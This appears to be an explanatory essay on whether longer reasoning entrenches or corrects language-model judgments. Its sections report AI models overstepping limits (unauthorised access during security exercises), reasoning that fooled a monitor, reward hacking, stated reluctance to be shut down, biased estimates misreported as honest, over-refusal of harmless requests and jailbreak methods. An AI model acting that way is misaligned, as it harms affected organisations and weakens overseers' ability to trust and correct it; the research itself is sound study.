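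Four ordinary models changed 22.8% of their verdicts when they were asked to give a short explanation before the verdict. Some of these changes were random, since the models gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of stories even when the prompt stayed the same. Explaining first also reduced the share of verdicts that put all the blame on one side, from 71.0% to 67.2%. The experiment doesn't show whether the new verdicts were better.

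Four reasoning models were similarly sensitive. Across 1,200 stories, some of them reworded, 19.4% of their verdicts changed with the question format. The ordinary models' rates were between 22% and 28% for pairs of these formats, but those rates came from 100 unaltered stories, and most of the reasoning models had no direct counterpart among the ordinary ones. The verdicts still depended on the format after long deliberation, but it is unclear from this comparison whether reasoning helped a little or not at all.

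In the traces, when a model rechecked its reasoning under all three ways of asking, its verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Rechecking probably marks stories that are hard to judge, and may not have caused the instability itself. When one model rechecked its judgment of a story, the others did so 85.2% of the time. QwQ-32B, which often went back and forth with "but wait", changed its verdict most often, at 22.9%, which looks more like indecision than entrenchment.

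A model's justification can also be more stable than the choice it supports. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had another model classify their justifications by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The justifications fell into the top two stages 86% of the time, and telling the models to reason step by step made no significant difference. Some models gave higher-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages, a mismatch that was smallest in the largest reasoning models. The mismatch isn't necessarily a contradiction, because Kohlberg's stages describe the reasons people give, and people at any stage can defend either choice.

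### Firmer economic choices without a common direction

Choices between investments make it possible to separate how firmly a model chooses from what it prefers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offered models pairs of portfolios and fitted their choices to a simple measure of value:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, a measure of risk, and β is the model's aversion to risk. A second number, κ, measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Leaving aside any preference for a position in the list, the log-odds of choosing portfolio A over portfolio B are κ(V_A − V_B). A larger κ means less random choices.

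The paper re-estimated both numbers for four small models after prompting them to reason. As an example, the last column gives the chance, calculated from those estimates, that the model prefers a portfolio with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30 to a safer one with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10.

| Model | κ, direct → reasoned | β, direct → reasoned | Chance of choosing the riskier portfolio |
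|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 48% → 57% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 40% → 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 43% → 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 73% → 82% |

Reasoning made all four models choose less randomly, though only slightly in Gemma's case. It shifted attitudes to risk one way in two models and the opposite way in the other two. In the example, Gemma and Qwen move further in the direction they already leaned, as expected if reasoning entrenches bias, while Llama and Ministral reverse their preference. Less random choices are therefore not evidence that a model has kept its original preference.

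The firmer choices didn't reflect what the portfolios offered any more closely. Reasoning also strengthened the models' preference for a position, and this preference grew faster than κ in all four models, so a general loss of randomness can't fully explain it. Estimates that include this preference imply that Llama with reasoning would choose the riskier portfolio about 95% of the time when it came first and about 9% when it came second, compared with 52% and 43% without reasoning.

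### Estimates that stop at a welcome answer

A model can also revise its answer freely and still end up where its values point. In *Value Leakage*, the main test asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet. If the estimate came out above a threshold, money would go to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side half the time. If p is the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions, then

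bias = 2(p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so around 90% of their estimates led to the good donation. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the leading models, at 0.16.

In one example involving a bet, an estimate below 40 million giraffe spots would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then reconsidered the number of spots per giraffe and lowered its total to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. As it did so, it repeatedly wrote that it was giving its honest estimate regardless of the bet.

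In every model, the final estimate was more biased than the first one in the trace. For Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort, the gap between the typical estimates in the two versions grew from 8% of the threshold to 24% during reasoning.

This growth is compatible with the earlier finding that longer traces were less biased, because the longer traces tended to start from unwelcome estimates. With Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort, 92% of the traces that started on the good side ended there, and 48% of those that started on the bad side ended on the good side.

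To see how this can mislead, suppose that half the traces start on each side, and that the bad starts produce all the long traces:

| Traces | Ending on the good side | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| Short, from a good start | 92% | 0.84 |
| Long, from a bad start | 48% | −0.04 |
| All | 70% | 0.40 |

The long traces look almost unbiased. But the first estimates had no bias at all in this example, and reasoning created the whole 0.40.

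Changing the effort setting gives better evidence for correction, because the comparison doesn't depend on where a particular trace started. Higher effort lowered the bias here, and also in a test where models had to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. So models can drift towards a welcome answer within a trace and still be less biased overall at higher effort. The effort setting may change more than the length of the trace, but these results are still evidence that more reasoning can help.

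The Martingale Score could miss this kind of bias, because the model holds on to a preferred outcome rather than to its first answer. If the model favors high estimates, low starting estimates will tend to rise while high ones stay where they are. This gives a negative slope, whereas entrenchment as the score measures it would give a positive one. Detecting the bias requires changing which outcome the model prefers, as the two versions of the bet did.

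### What "correct" can mean without an answer key

Researchers can't measure a forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known, but they can check sooner whether the forecast depends on something that shouldn't matter. In another test from *Value Leakage*, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. The true probability can't depend on which company the user mentions, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

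A choice between risk and return has no single correct answer, even in hindsight, because it depends on what the investor wants. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore tests whether models' preferences are coherent. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up back where it started with less money. When answering directly, all the models ranked options consistently in at least 95% of cases, except Claude Haiku 4.5, at 86%. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, they always chose it. The paper didn't repeat these checks with reasoning on. When a model manages someone's money, the correct choice is the one that person would want, and even a perfectly coherent model may be more cautious or more reckless than they are.

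Moral verdicts are even harder to evaluate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that when no verdict is correct by definition, researchers can't dismiss a model's instability as random error around the truth. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for an answer key, because they may have learned the same opinion from similar text. Stability under rewording is a useful requirement, but a model that called every action permissible would meet it. These tests can show that a verdict moved for a bad reason, but not that a firmer verdict is a better one. On moral questions, researchers can therefore measure only the part of the entrenchment claim about whether reasoning makes a model settle more firmly on the view it already leaned towards.

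## What happens over long sequences of agent actions

A model weighing a moral dilemma has only its own text to go on, but an agent can also test its beliefs against the world. An agent reasons, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result and reasons again. After t steps it has a history

h_t = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t)

where x is the task, a₁ to a_t are its actions, with any reasoning the software keeps, and o₁ to o_t are the results. A failed test can reveal a mistake that further thought would have missed. But the agent also rereads its own earlier conclusions whenever it decides what to do next, and it may act on a wrong one in a way it can't undo.

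### How errors lead to more errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the longest task it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. An accuracy of 99% per step gives it an even chance of completing 69 steps, and 99.9% gives it an even chance of completing 693. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that it rises after a model has seen its own mistakes.

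In the experiment, models kept a running total, looking up one number per turn and adding it. The researchers rewrote a chosen share of a model's earlier answers to make them wrong, then checked whether it added correctly at turn 100. They judged only the latest addition, so an inherited error didn't count against the model. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters added almost perfectly after a long, correct history, but still did worse after one with errors.

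Thinking removed the self-conditioning effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This is evidence against entrenchment, but the software had deleted the earlier reasoning traces, and the new traces didn't refer back to earlier answers. The models may have avoided self-conditioning because they reasoned from scratch each turn. Showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns also reduced the effect. Prompting them to reason step by step while keeping the old reasoning in the history did not remove it.

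Deleting old reasoning hurts an agent's performance when later steps depend on it. In ARC Prize's game tests, GPT-6 Astra did far better when the software preserved its reasoning between turns.

Telling a model that an action has failed can make it more likely to repeat the action. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), models choosing among four candidate commands picked the failed one with probability 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after seeing it fail. According to a follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), most of the harm came from the text of the failed command itself. The six models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to current agents.

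### Reasoning instead of testing

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early study of reasoning models as agents, argued that they think when they should be testing. It examined about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software tasks. Some agents kept planning without acting, some issued several actions that depended on one another without waiting for results, and some stopped because they predicted an outcome they hadn't checked. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more of this behaviour. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs.

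More reasoning did not make overthinking worse in OpenAI's o1, the only model the study tested at two effort settings. At low effort, o1 had an average overthinking score of 2.77 and fixed 21.0% of the bugs. At high effort, it scored 2.43 and fixed 29.1%. When o1 could call tools through its built-in interface, its score fell to 1.05 and it fixed 47.7%. Much of the apparent overthinking therefore seems to have come from how the software connected the model to its tools.

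### Early commitment in coding agents

Many agents that fail seem to go wrong early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models using the command line. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. By step 7, half the runs had made the error that decided the outcome, and by about step 12, half were past recovery. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

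The most common cause of failure, in 30.7% of cases, was an unchecked assumption by the agent. One agent saw a message that a program was missing, concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and built everything in the wrong place. After a run was past recovery, 24% of agents mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

These timings depend on hindsight, because Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people finalised them knowing that the run had failed. "Past recovery" meant only that the agent did not recover.

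Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the loss directly. They restored an agent's files and history as they stood at a given step, let it continue many times from there, and counted how often it succeeded:

V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, remaining steps)

They did this for 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, using about 330 continuations per run. Judge models also read the runs and marked the first mistake in each. At about two-thirds of the marked steps the researchers tested, the agent's chance of success did not drop. The same was true of five of the ten steps they tested from a human annotator's labels. The step-7 figure from Zhao and colleagues may therefore be less precise than it looks.

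The measurements also show when an agent should restart. For example, it should restart if a fresh attempt would succeed 60% of the time in the remaining steps and continuing would succeed 10% of the time. Restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge chose did not help. A restart removes both the agent's earlier text and its changes to the files, so it isn't clear which had made continuing less likely to succeed. The agent also had thinking turned off, so these results don't show whether reasoning makes early commitment better or worse.

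### The same wrong fix on every run

Repeated runs show whether an agent would make the same mistake if it started over. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Model | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five wrong fixes out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 |
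| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 |

The five wrong fixes for a task tended to resemble one another. On all five runs of a task that required removing an automatic conversion, Claude instead spent 30 to 50 steps adding a warning about it. Mehta compared the wrong fixes with fixes for unrelated tasks, which is a weak test because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same code.

Agents can reach the same mistake by different routes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason and colleagues showing that repeated runs of a coding agent diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. If those runs share a stable misreading of the task, they could still converge on the same mistake.

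However, different models often misread a task in the same way. GPT-5 made the same mistake as Claude on the conversion task, in only seven steps. All four models failed the same eight of the 50 tasks. On each of another 16 tasks, just one model produced five wrong fixes, but the overlaps Mehta reports imply that this was Llama 4, the weakest of the four, on at least ten of them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the top agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all fail the same 51 of 500 tasks. Misleading bug reports, flawed tests or a shared lack of ability could explain such failures without entrenchment.

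Telling models to state their understanding of a bug before editing any code barely changed their success rates in Mehta's tests. Claude's went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first didn't help either (44.0%), perhaps because an agent that misreads a bug can write a test with the same misreading. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) proposes a stricter remedy, in which the software blocks an edit until the agent has gathered specified evidence, for example by reading the code that calls the function being edited.

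### Effort settings on agent benchmarks

Higher effort can greatly improve an agent's coding. Digital Applied (2026), quoting Anthropic's figures, reports that on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of difficult programming tasks, scores in the Claude Fable 5 family rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at "max". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every setting.

Models sometimes do worse at the highest setting than at a lower one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows a lower pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, at "max" than at "xhigh", the setting below it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows the same drop for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode Main. On Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated business, Fable 5 did best at "high" rather than "max".

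Small reversals may be noise, since Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark. An agent can also damage work that was already correct, though this seems uncommon. In *Termination Lag* (2026), between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix ended with an incorrect one. That is well below the rate at which Gemma 4-12b-it lost correct answers within a single trace on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because a coding agent can run tests. We can't tell from any of these scores whether the agents that failed at "max" were holding on to their first idea.

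### The 2026 security-test incidents

In real incidents at Anthropic, agents explained away evidence over many hours. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, then published a harmful package in a public software repository.

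Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases mainly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and acted recklessly.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of them. The fresh copies saw neither the instruction nor the model's reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the difference. The copies also had to say directly whether each result was a sign of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had often not addressed that question.

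The change over time is better evidence that the instruction was not the only cause, because the instruction stayed the same throughout. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after it chose the harmful plan, in about 15% by action 250, and in almost none by the time it carried out the plan, around action 1,400. The share rose to about 40% after the software condensed the history a second time, but the first condensation had no such effect.

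The text of the reasoning strongly affected whether a second model, an internal research model, stopped its attack. The model had originally stopped after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. It always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real, and never when the reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

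So the false instruction probably gave the model its initial belief, and the model's own accumulating text and actions helped to sustain it. Rerunning the whole exercise without the false statement would test this more directly. Models can also behave this way without being given a false statement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Models don't need to believe they are in a simulation either. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and an early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption.

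The stated belief may also have been more a justification for Mythos 5's actions than their cause. When replays included stronger signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of them, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often. Its reasoning also misled a monitoring model, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

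Anthropic didn't compare different amounts of reasoning in these experiments, so the results don't show that thinking longer made the bias worse. Training appears to affect how biased the reasoning is. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score for biased reasoning was 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for a version trained on more exercises about respecting limits, including some that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible.

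### When feedback breaks a fixed belief

A result can correct an agent's wrong belief only if the agent can't easily explain it in terms of that belief. In one of the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, a command to change folders failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. Another command reported the problem 21 steps later. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes a similar problem in a mechanical puzzle, where failed moves caused no visible change and the model kept repeating them.

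Agents can also miss a bug after reaching the feature that contains it. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) asked 14 agents to find bugs by using running software. They reached the faulty feature in 75.4% of runs but found the cause in only 43.8%. They fixed the bug in 41.0%, so an agent that understood the failure could usually repair it.

Zhao and colleagues report that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this difference comes from how the measure is defined, because in failed runs the first signal often came after recovery was already impossible. Still, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, so agents often change course.

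In the Anthropic incidents, suggestive evidence had little effect on Mythos 5, but explicit statements changed its behavior. When the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it immediately 90% of the time. When the model took three more turns between the reminder and the same decision, it stopped only 40% of the time.

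The feedback also has to address the agent's reason for continuing. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so further proof made almost no difference. It acted against the target in 69% of replays without the proof and 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the agent only read and changed nothing. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

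An agent may keep explaining evidence away because it has no acceptable way to stop. The internal research model's task had become impossible because its original target had shut down. In replays where Anthropic added an option to end the task without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of discovering the shutdown. In replays that started later, when the model was debating whether its surroundings were real, it took the option within ten turns only 40% of the time.

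## Whether more deliberation makes models safer

Mythos 5 reasoned at length during its security exercise and still acted recklessly. Yet developers rely on reasoning to make models safer, because some dangers are hard to spot without it. For example, a user can encode a forbidden request or split it across a long document. A model that reasons first can work out what the user wants and compare it with the rules, instead of reacting only to the text as it appears, as it would have to if it answered immediately.

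### Teaching models to reason about their rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) turned this idea into a training method, used for o1 and its successors. Earlier safety training mostly gave models examples of good and bad responses, from which they had to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the rules and how to apply them.

OpenAI took a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant safety rules in its system prompt, and collected responses whose reasoning referred to them. It then deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, which taught it to recall the rules without seeing them in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded responses that a second model, which was given the rules, rated highly.

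In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a payment method that the police can't trace. The request is in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

Compared with GPT-4o and other models, o1 was better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Both results matter because a model could avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of thinking before answering from the effect of learning the rules.

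Other researchers have since applied the method to weaker models by training them on a stronger model's reasoning traces. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model.

*RAPO* (2026), which proposes another training method, explains how safety reasoning can work and how it can fail. Once a model has written that a task is harmful, that judgement becomes part of its context and influences what it writes next. The influence is weaker when the request is complex and the reasoning trace is long but contains little about safety. On this account, extra reasoning could make a model less safe if most of it is about how to do the task.

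### Harm that appears only after reasoning

The best evidence that deliberation makes models safer comes from requests that look harmless until the model combines their parts. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split 100 harmful requests into fragments, hid them in long texts, and asked models to describe the complete procedure. When the request appeared whole, 15 models gave safe responses at least 95% of the time on average. When the models had to assemble it from fragments, the average was 55% with no surrounding text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text.

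The models could usually assemble the fragments. GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed harmless procedures from similar fragments in 95–100% of cases, so finding and combining fragments was not its main difficulty.

Higher effort helped a great deal. The table gives the share of safe responses from GPT-OSS-120B:

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
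| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Fu and colleagues also report overall rates of 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4%. The 27.0% can't be a simple average over the three text lengths they tested, because the rates at two of those lengths, 72% and 12%, would bring the average to 28% even if the third were zero. The rise with effort is clear whether or not the overall rates are simple averages.

The reasoning traces suggest that this happens because the model recognises harm more often when it reasons for longer. In GPT-OSS-20B with 16,000 tokens of text, the share of responses in which the model failed to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% at low effort to 13.0% at high effort. Further reasoning often corrected the model's immediate tendency to comply.

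However, Fu and colleagues counted a response as safe unless it completely fulfilled the harmful request, so muddled answers counted as safe. They also didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests at each effort level, so part of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. If reasoning changes these numbers to 80 and 30, the model has become more cautious but no better at telling the requests apart, since it still refuses 50 more harmful requests than harmless ones. If they change to 80 and 5, its judgement has improved.

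In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured how often four open models complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones, sampling 32 responses to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority decision to comply or refuse stayed the same for 70–97% of requests. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more often, which makes it more likely that greater caution explains part of the improvement Fu and colleagues saw in that model.

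The model's decision to refuse or comply was often predictable before it had written any reasoning. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first token of the trace predicted it with 76–88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This isn't necessarily a fault, because many requests are plainly harmful or harmless.

Ri and colleagues then cut the traces at several points and sampled eight responses from each cut. They measured disagreement as

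4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The value is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. After only a fifth of the trace, the average was below 0.2, about what a model would score if it made the same decision 95% of the time. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly completes a decision already made. But the measure compares responses from the same cut, so it would also be low if a model was sure of refusing at one point and sure of complying at a later one. The comparison with thinking off is better evidence that most decisions don't change.

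Some traces look more deliberative than they are. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between sentences favouring refusal and sentences favouring compliance, but most of these switches (71–92%) did not significantly change the chance of refusal. Those that did nearly always shifted it in the direction of the new argument, so genuine deliberation happens, but rarely.

Training models on safety reasoning changed their behaviour much more. Ri and colleagues describe the result as mostly a trade of one error for another, but the gap between the two refusal rates shows a more varied picture:

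| Model and training method | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 13.1% → 69.1% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 7.1 → 24.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 29.4% → 82.3% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 8.2 → 32.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 73.5% → 28.3% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 28.6 → 13.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, RAPO | 73.5% → 56.0% | 44.9% → 67.5% | 28.6 → −11.5 points |

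The Qwen and Olmo models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though they refused nearly half of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B became worse at it, and after RAPO training it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The researchers chose difficult requests of both kinds, so these rates are much worse than they would be in ordinary use.

Results also differ by the type of attack. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that models were generally less safe with slow thinking than with fast thinking when nobody was trying to trick them. When attackers added misleading reasoning to the prompt, thinking helped the GPT-OSS models but harmed many Qwen3 models. Thinking consistently helped when attackers wrote the opening of a harmful response for the model to continue, probably because it let the model reconsider first. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic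 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that forcing shorter reasoning traces can make answers less harmful. It also suggests that models may have enough safety knowledge but fail to use it while reasoning.

### Shutdown questions and moral pressure

Reasoning can also weaken a model's immediate safe answer. Gema and colleagues asked models about being turned off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more, the share of its responses that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. It usually dismissed the question without reasoning, denying any sense of self-preservation, but with more reasoning it often expressed reluctance to lose the chance to interact and help.

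Most of the other models gave stable answers at every reasoning length. The test also measured Claude's stated preference, not whether it would resist a shutdown. The fall from 60% to 47% brings the answers closer to an even split, so it could partly reflect the variation between samples that Hägele and colleagues found on such questions, rather than a stronger wish to keep running.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how nine models respond to pressure from others. They asked moral questions with two options, then repeated them with a note claiming, without argument, that experts or most people favoured one option. When the note cited moral authorities and contradicted the answer key, GPT-4o abandoned an answer that matched the key in 9.98% of cases. This rose to 32.12% after one or two sentences of reasoning, and to 56.0% in a smaller set of trials with no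 limit on the length of the reasoning.

The other models didn't all follow this pattern. The table combines pressure from experts and from the majority:

| Model | Gives up an answer matching the key, direct → reasoned | Corrects an answer against the key, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.1% → 34.1% | 15.3% → 31.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2% → 48.5% | 62.4% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.4% → 31.3% | 12.4% → 33.9% |
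| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% → 57.1% | 36.5% → 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% → 74.5% | 62.2% → 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.5% → 90.7% | 12.5% → 92.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.6% → 33.4% | 46.2% → 33.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.4% → 35.5% | 44.5% → 38.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% → 51.5% | 39.7% → 51.8% |

Reasoning made six models yield more to misleading pressure and three yield less. Helpful pressure had almost the same effect, which Kim and Flanigan interpret as an inability to tell good moral advice from bad. But before any pressure, the models matched the answer key only about half the time, no better than guessing. If the key is unrelated to how a model judges these questions, the model will necessarily yield to "helpful" and "misleading" pressure equally often. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can tell good moral advice from bad, though it does show that reasoning can make a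 model more suggestible.

When a model gave in on a moral question after reasoning, it had worked the note into a faulty argument in about 82% of traces. In about 35% of traces on factual questions, the model reached the right conclusion but then gave the other answer. However, GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, and Kim and Flanigan prompted it to reason, so models trained to reason may resist the pressure better.

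### Cheating on tasks

A model games its specification when it earns a high score in a way its developers or users didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model could do this. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. The model could pass the loose automatic check by inventing a summary for that file, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did after reading the checking program.

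All six models with adjustable reasoning cheated more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The increase was largest in OpenAI's models. But every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced cheating, and the two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning. A little reasoning may therefore reduce cheating even in a model that cheats more when it reasons at length.

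Training had a larger and more consistent effect than reasoning effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate of cheating rose by between 32% and 170%. The rise averaged about 300% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Some of it may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

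Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three small models on data in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples showed reward hacking, another name for this kind of cheating. They then used a classifier to look for signs of reward hacking in each model's internal activity. Prompting the models to reason strengthened these signs in Llama and Falcon models trained on 5% or 10% reward-hacking examples, but not in models trained on none.

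This seems to show that reasoning amplifies cheating only in models that already tend to cheat, but the evidence is limited. The effect was weak or reversed in Qwen. In models trained mostly on bad examples, the signal was already so high that it had little room to grow. Wilhelm and colleagues had also trained the classifier to label the model trained on no bad examples as not cheating, so its low readings for that model are unsurprising. A rise in the internal signal also doesn't necessarily mean more cheating in the answers.

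Knowing that an action is wrong may not be enough to stop a model. In a 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI writes that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly, unprompted, about what the grader will reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post, describes models that often recognised an alignment test, reasoned at length, and then chose the misaligned action. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they cheat more often.

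### Does reasoning strengthen what training installed?

These results suggest that reasoning may strengthen whatever tendencies a model learned in training. A model that has learned a rule well would apply it more reliably after reasoning, while a model with a harmful tendency would generate more reasons to follow it. This would explain why GPT-OSS became safer with more reasoning effort and why a little training on cheating made some models more susceptible to the effect of reasoning.

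Research on honesty appears to support the idea that deliberation makes models safer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant losing out, such as missing a raise by admitting that a teammate had done the work. Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made honesty more likely in every family of open models tested, and longer reasoning generally increased it further. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

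Yuan and colleagues propose that honesty acts as an attractor. When they reworded the dilemma or sampled again, deceptive answers changed more easily than honest ones. Part of that difference follows from how often each kind of answer occurs. If a model had a 20% chance of answering deceptively on every dilemma, 80% of its deceptive answers would change on a second try, compared with 20% of its honest ones. The internal measurements are better evidence. In Gemma 3 12B, moving gradually between the internal states behind two honest answers never made the honest choice unlikely, while moving between those behind two deceptive answers made the deceptive choice unlikely about 16% of the time.

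Even here, reasoning reversed many first answers instead of entrenching them, changing them from deceptive to honest. The disposition it strengthened must therefore be the model's general tendency, not its lean on a particular question.

A simple version of the argument makes predictions that one can check. If a model chooses an option with probability p when answering directly, reasoning might raise the odds to some power k greater than 1:

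p′ / (1 − p′) = (p / (1 − p))^k

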